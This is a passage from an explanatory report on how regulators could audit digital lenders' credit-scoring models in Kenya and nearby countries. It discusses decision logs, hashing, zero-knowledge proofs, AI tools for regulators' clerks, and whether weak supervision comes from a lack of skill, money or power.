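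The agency had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, so it missed things that a checklist might have caught. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The Comptroller checked the regulator much as the engineering colleges checked Gujarat's auditors, by repeating its work and comparing the results. A finance ministry or national audit office could check a central bank the same way.

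### What each kind of access proves

New York's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Two auditors can therefore reach the same verdict from very different evidence.

Outcome records support the firmest conclusions about the past, but they can't show what next month's model will do. If the file is complete and shows that Tausi approved 42% of women and 60% of men, those rates are correct whatever model it used.

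With queries, a single pair of test applications can prove that a cheaper phone lowers the score. Proving that the phone never matters is harder. If an auditor changes the phone in a random sample of real applications and no score moves, a common rule of thumb gives the largest share of applicants who could still be affected, with 95% confidence:

largest plausible share ≈ 3 ÷ number tested

After 300 tests without a change, up to 1% of applicants might still get a different score. In a million applications, that is up to 10,000 people.

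An auditor who has the model, its training data and its documents can also find out why the phone matters, for example because the lender trained the model on very few women with cheap phones. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to a system's inner workings and development records allows much closer scrutiny than queries alone. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers can't interpret the results without knowing this. They write about state-of-the-art AI systems. Queries reveal more about a credit model with 260 numerical features than about a chatbot, so a regulator that can't get full access should still test the model.

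Even an auditor with full access can assess only the model it is given, which could differ from the one the lender uses to make decisions.

### Tying the model to real decisions

The simplest safeguard is to run past decisions through the model and check whether the scores match those the lender acted on. The auditor must choose the decisions, and should find some outside the lender's files, for example by asking borrowers for their M-Pesa statements. People whom Tausi refused have no payout to trace, so the central bank could require lenders to text every applicant the decision and a reference number, which applicants could then show to an auditor. By the same rule of thumb, if 500 randomly chosen decisions all match, probably at most about 0.6% of the decisions in that period came from anything other than the model.

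This works only if the lender has kept the data the model used. Achieng's balance and airtime purchases will have changed since March, and Tausi may have retrained the model twice. India's June 2026 draft requires a log of changes to each model. A decision log would add a row for every application, with the date, reference number, model version, feature values, score, cut-off in force and decision. Tausi would also have to keep every old version of the model.

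*Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying the claims of AI agents, uses New York's hiring law to show why such records should exist from the start. Without them, the auditor has to reconstruct each candidate's score afterwards.

Storage is not an obstacle. At eight bytes per feature, an application with 260 features takes up about 2 kilobytes, so two million applications a year would need around 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

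A lender could still edit its log before an audit. To make such edits detectable, Tausi can run each day's log through a hash function, a standard program that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to alter the file without changing the string. Every evening, Tausi would send the central bank that day's string and the number of applications, and a clerk would only have to save them. Months later, the auditor would run the same program on Tausi's log and compare the results with the saved strings.

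A match proves that nobody has changed the log since that evening, but the auditor still needs applicants' text messages to check that the entries were correct to begin with and that Tausi logged every application.

Cryptographic proofs go a step further, and could help where a lender refuses to reveal its model. The usual kind is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. In credit scoring it would work like this:

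1. Tausi registers a hash of its model with the central bank, which fixes the model without revealing it.
2. When Achieng applies, Tausi scores her and records a hash of her features.
3. Tausi's computer produces a proof that the registered model, applied to those features, gives a default probability of 7%.
4. The central bank checks the proof with a small program, without seeing the model or Achieng's data.

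Producing a proof takes far more computing power than calculating the score, though checking the proof is quick. Producing one for a simple scorecard takes much less computing power than for a large neural network.

The proof covers only the calculation. The registered model may discriminate, or its label may count rollovers as a good outcome. Tausi may have offered Achieng a different loan from the one her score implied, or a loan officer may have overruled the score. Applications without a proof may have gone through some other process, so the central bank would have to compare the number of proofs with the number of applicants. The features may also be wrong. If Tausi's parser counted the KSh 2,000 from Achieng's brother as income, the proof would still be valid, but the score would be based on a mistake.

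If a licence requires the lender to open its model, rerunning 500 logged decisions gives nearly the same information as a proof with much less effort. Proofs make most sense for models that a lender buys from a seller who won't disclose them. Even with a proof, someone still has to phone Achieng to ask what the KSh 2,000 was for.

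## Is the shortage one of skill, money or power?

Random assignment of auditors, repeat checks and decision logs help borrowers only if somebody in authority orders them. The World Bank reports that regulators find scoring models too technical to examine. Eticas says the checks don't happen because nobody funds them. Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo argue in *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power* that Kenya's lending law left out the country's largest lenders because they matter so much to the state. Each explanation implies a different remedy.

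| Explanation | Remedy | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: regulators can't examine the models | Outside analysts, staff shared between countries, better software | A regulator gets analysts, but the largest lenders still go unchecked |
| Money: nobody pays for checks | A levy on lenders, or audits as a condition of funding | A regulator gets the money and spends it on reviews that never touch the model |
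| Power: the largest lenders stay outside the rules | The same conduct rules for every small digital loan, whoever makes it | The rules reach the largest lenders, but their models still go unchecked |

Regulators mostly blame skill. In the Cambridge survey, authorities in poorer countries reported a lack of expertise or resources far more often than an unclear mandate. But an authority that has never tried to inspect its largest lender may not know it lacks the power to do so.

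### Borrowing analysts

Kenya's competition authority announced an inquiry into digital credit in February 2020 and brought in researchers from Innovations for Poverty Action to provide the skill it lacked. In April it asked regulated and unregulated lenders for every loan transaction since January 2019, along with each borrower's sex, date of birth and phone number. That autumn the researchers phoned 793 people who used digital finance.

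Without examining any scoring models, the inquiry produced findings that no Kenyan authority had previously had the data to reach. In the survey, 77% of mobile loan users said they had been unable to repay a loan at least once. At Provider F, the lender with the most detailed records, customers who had never paid late were paying more than the average price after their seventh loan. A general price rise explained part of the increase, but Putman and colleagues still found an increase after allowing for it. A lender whose behavioural score works should be able to offer such customers a lower price, but Provider F charged them more.

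Outside analysts couldn't make up for missing data. Some lenders sent incomplete files or left out the length of their loans, so the researchers had to work out who had repaid late. They recommended a second round with the full participation of the leading lenders, and quarterly reports on what borrowers actually pay. They also proposed a monitoring tool that Innovations for Poverty Action would help build and the authorities' own staff would later run.

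Parliament was debating a new lending law when the inquiry's report came out in May 2021. The competition authority later wrote that the law included its recommendations on consumer welfare. Upadhyaya and colleagues point out that the law left out the proposal to monitor lenders through their loan records.

The authority has continued to enforce ordinary consumer law, which requires no data science. Karanja and Kimonye, lawyers at Bowmans Kenya, describe a settlement in which the lender Mogo Auto agreed to pay KSh 10.85 million over allegations that it had misled customers and treated them unfairly.

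### Sharing staff and collecting data automatically

Several small regulators could share a team of analysts and split the cost. But the law requires a lender in Lusaka to answer Zambia's central bank, not a team based in Nairobi, and privacy law may keep its customers' records in the country. The regulators could avoid both problems by sharing a file format and the code to analyse the files. Each central bank would run the code on its own lenders' files and send the others only the totals. Pooling would not help with a lender that its own country's law doesn't cover.

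Software can also collect loan records directly from lenders, and the volume is manageable. Kenya's licensed lenders had made 8.37 million loans as of May 2026 (Kipkemoi 2026, *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders*). At about 100 bytes per loan, the records would take up less than a gigabyte.

Such software would mainly help by checking files as they arrive. A program can reject a file with no due dates on the day the lender sends it, whereas the Kenyan researchers had to work around the missing dates months later. It can't detect loans that the lender left out, so somebody still has to check the file against borrowers' payout messages.

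### Do AI tools replace the analyst?

Much of the skill that regulators lack is in cleaning files and writing code, and current AI models can do a great deal of this from a plain description. A clerk at a central bank could ask what share of each lender's loans went to people who had repaid that lender within the previous two days, and get the answer along with the code. The Bank of Tanzania's pilot needed a consulting firm for that kind of work.

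The clerk may not notice when a plausible answer is wrong. Suppose a lender writes 3 April as 04/03, with the month first, and the tool reads it as 4 March. A loan repaid on its due date would appear 30 days late. An experienced analyst would probably wonder why so many customers paid exactly 30 days late, but a clerk might send the lender a warning letter.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has staff who can catch such errors. It uses AI to review firms' documents, speed up routine casework and help investigators spot signs of financial crime across separate datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Becomes Part of the Machinery of UK Financial Supervision* (2026). These tools save time for people who already know the work, but a regulator with no data scientists would have to use them in place of that expertise. The British example therefore gives little indication of how many mistakes would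 get through in Lusaka or Nairobi.

Before relying on such a tool, a central bank could test whether it helps clerks find faults in loan files. The bank would plant known faults in invented files, such as missing rollovers or a late fee higher than the published one. Clerks with the AI tool, clerks without it and an experienced analyst would each look for the faults, and the bank would count the faults they found and their false alarms. The test needs many faults to give a precise result. If the clerks with AI found 17 out of 20, their real success rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. With 200 faults and the same success rate, the range would narrow to roughly 80% to 90%.

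If the tools pass their tests, a lack of skill becomes a much weaker explanation for the shortage, because a regulator could analyse loan records without specialists. It would still need the legal power to demand the records and staff with time to act on the results.

### Who pays for supervision

Kenya's licensing backlog is the best local evidence that money matters. By March 2024, two years after the rules took effect, the central bank had licensed 51 of 480 applicants. The others could keep lending while they waited. Interviewees told Upadhyaya and colleagues that the bank's small supervision team couldn't keep up with the applications. By 1 October 2026 the number of licensed lenders had reached 281, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). The bank had gone from issuing about two licences a month to more than seven. Extra staff could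 explain the change, but so could applicants who had learned to fill in the forms.

The central bank has since raised lenders' compliance fees steeply and set a fine of KSh 1 million for paying the annual fee late, in regulations published around the start of October 2026, according to Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms*. The fees could work like the levy that would fund independent auditors, provided the bank spends them on supervision.

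The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) lists new reporting duties, on-site inspections and an enforceable code of conduct, then states that they will bring no additional regulatory cost. Its cost-benefit analysis discusses only banks that break banking law, although the regulations are for non-bank lenders. It also says the regulations "will not impact the Public". The text seems to come from a different rule, and it gives no sign that anyone estimated what supervising hundreds of lenders would take.

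Still, a bigger budget might only pay for more of the same review. Kipkemoi reports that the central bank looks at applicants' business models, their consumer protection measures and the character of their owners and managers. In a draft of the regulations, the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) asked each licence applicant for about 30 items, but not the scoring model. The closest item was a description of how the lender classifies its loans and when it treats one as non-performing, which would reveal part of Tausi Credit's definition of default. The draft also let the bank ask for "any other information", so it could request the label, the list of features and the cut-off without a new law. If lenders pay more and the bank still doesn't ask for these, money wasn't the main obstacle.

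### How Kenya's law left out its largest lenders

Kenya's largest digital lenders grew out of its mobile-money system. Safaricom launched M-Pesa in 2007, and M-Shwari followed in 2012. KCB, a large bank, then created KCB M-Pesa with Safaricom. App companies such as Tala and Branch also entered the market. In 2019 Safaricom and its partner banks added Fuliza, an overdraft that completes an M-Pesa payment when the customer's balance is too low.

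In these partnerships, the bank holds the loans and Safaricom provides access to customers. An algorithm scores the customers on data that include their mobile-money transactions. Tausi has to reconstruct those transactions from text messages, so the partnerships have better data as well as easier access to borrowers.

Fuliza's growth shows how much that access is worth. Innovations for Poverty Action's *New Consumer Protection and Competition Policies Are Needed* describes an overdraft linked to mobile money, apparently Fuliza, that became Kenya's top digital loan within months of its launch in 2019. Its lending grew by 232% in a year, and in the first half of 2022 Fuliza lent KSh 1.6 billion a day.

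The central bank supervised banks, but no financial regulator supervised the app companies, which took no deposits. Banks' products could also escape rules. When parliament capped bank interest in 2016 at four percentage points above the central bank's rate, the companies behind M-Shwari persuaded a court that the cap didn't apply to them because they charged fees, not interest.

By 2020 the press was reporting harassment by debt collectors, heavy debts and suicides in Kenya, and it mostly blamed "rogue" app lenders, many of them foreign. A private member's bill that year did not pass, and a new bill followed in April 2021. The app lenders' association commissioned a study from the accounting firm PwC to support its case, and parliament dropped a requirement for minimum capital. In December 2021 the president signed the amendment to the Central Bank of Kenya Act, which gave the bank power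 to license digital lenders. ITWeb Africa's *Central Bank of Kenya reins in digital lenders* reports that the regulations of March 2022 gave lenders six months to comply and barred them from shaming defaulters through their phone contacts.

| Date | Change | Lenders it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Cap on bank interest, later repealed, and a rule that the central bank must approve changes to products | Banks, although M-Shwari escaped the cap |
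| 2021–2022 | Licensing and a ban on debt shaming | Digital lenders that no other law covered |
| 2024 | Licensing widened from "digital" to "non-deposit-taking" lenders | Lenders that take no deposits and that no other law covers |
| October 2026 | Repayments must reduce the loan itself before fees and interest | Lenders that take no deposits |
| December 2026, a bill | Limit on interest after default | All lenders |

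The 2021 law did not apply to M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa or Fuliza, because banks make those loans. Upadhyaya and colleagues cite estimates that Safaricom and its partner banks control more than 80% of the digital loan market. In the competition authority's survey, 91% of mobile loan users had used at least one of the three products and only 38% had ever used any other.

These estimates are several years old, and the licensed lenders have grown quickly since. Their loans nearly doubled in 2025 to KSh 110.1 billion, according to Capital FM's *CBK* (2026). The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) puts outstanding digital loans at KSh 153.8 billion in June 2026. Comparing these totals with Fuliza's would not give a current market share, because Fuliza customers repay their overdrafts within days and the bank can lend the same shilling many times a year.

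### Was it power?

In its impact statement, the central bank said the 2021 law filled a gap by covering credit providers that no other law regulated. A deputy governor had made the same argument in 2020, complaining that companies which only lend fell outside the bank's authority. The bank could add that it already had to approve changes to banks' products, and that app lenders charged more. In 2021, the annual cost was estimated at 49% for KCB M-Pesa and 91% for M-Shwari, compared with 180% for Tala and Branch.

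This is a reasonable defence of starting with the apps, but the central bank is best at checking that banks are solvent. Late fees make a bank more solvent, so a supervisor concerned with solvency has little reason to object to them. Lenders can also take advantage of the boundary. One digital lender bought stakes in licensed microfinance banks, so it did not have to wait for a licence under the new rules.

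Upadhyaya and colleagues attribute the boundary to structural power, the influence a company has without lobbying because the government depends on it. Banks paid 36% of Kenya's corporate tax in 2022, and Safaricom pays about a tenth. The state uses M-Pesa for welfare payments and the Hustler Fund. Successive governments have also promoted Nairobi as a financial centre and treated digital loans as a way out of poverty, so they had little wish to restrain the lenders.

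The evidence for this account is mostly circumstantial. The researchers held 31 interviews but couldn't get one with the central bank or Safaricom, despite several attempts. They found no lobbying by Safaricom or its partners, and parliament didn't adopt the few changes that Safaricom requested. Structural power would explain the lack of lobbying, but a company that expected the law not to affect it wouldn't have lobbied either.

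Kenya's authorities also made Safaricom open M-Pesa to customers of other networks despite its resistance, although the idea dated from 2011 and took effect only in 2018. The central bank has penalised banks too. Business Daily reported in September 2026 that it had fined a record 33 of them over loan rates.

Events after the 2022 election fit the power explanation better. William Ruto had campaigned against the cost of credit, and weeks after he took office Safaricom and its banks halved Fuliza's daily charges on loans below KSh 1,000, though no new law required them to. The lenders could evidently afford to charge less, and the government preferred to nudge them.

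### What the newest rules change

The 2024 amendment widened licensing but kept the exemption for lenders that another law covers, and the August 2025 draft explicitly excluded banks. *A Refresher on the Licensing and Ongoing Compliance Requirements*, a guide by the law firm Spencer West, notes that unreasonable charges are now a ground for action against a lender's licence.

The October 2026 regulations could help borrowers who pay in parts. Suppose Achieng owes Tausi KSh 3,000 plus KSh 450 in interest and can pay only KSh 1,000. If the payment covers interest first, she still owes KSh 2,450 of the loan, and another month at 15% costs her KSh 367.50. If it reduces the loan first, she owes KSh 2,000 of it, and the next month costs KSh 300. Lenders and analysts find the order of payments unclear, according to Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans*.

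The bill now before Kenya's parliament would extend a rule called *in duplum*, which already protects bank customers, to every lender. Once a loan becomes non-performing, the lender could recover no more interest than the principal outstanding at that point. On this point banks have been under the stricter rule, which does not fit well with the view that the law simply favours them.

The bill's effect will depend on what its cap covers and how the central bank defines a non-performing loan. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) describes a cap on "interest", while the committee chairman behind the bill says it also covers fees and penalties. After the M-Shwari case, lenders would certainly test the difference in court. The central bank's 2025 draft defined a non-performing loan as an amount unpaid after the due date. Brian, who pays Tausi a fee to move his due date, would never reach that point, so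 the cap wouldn't protect him unless the central bank also counted rollovers.

The central bank could test all three explanations by asking the banks behind M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa and Fuliza for one row of data per loan, with the fees, the date of every repayment and the score, in the format it required from app lenders. It already supervises these banks, so it shouldn't need a new licensing law to ask. If the files arrived and nobody could interpret them, the shortage would be one of skill, and hired analysts could make a start for roughly the $70,000 that Tanzania's pilot cost. If the staff could read the files but had no budget to do so every year, the shortage would be one of money, and a levy would solve it. If the banks refused and faced no penalty, the shortage would be one of power, and neither analysts nor a levy would help.
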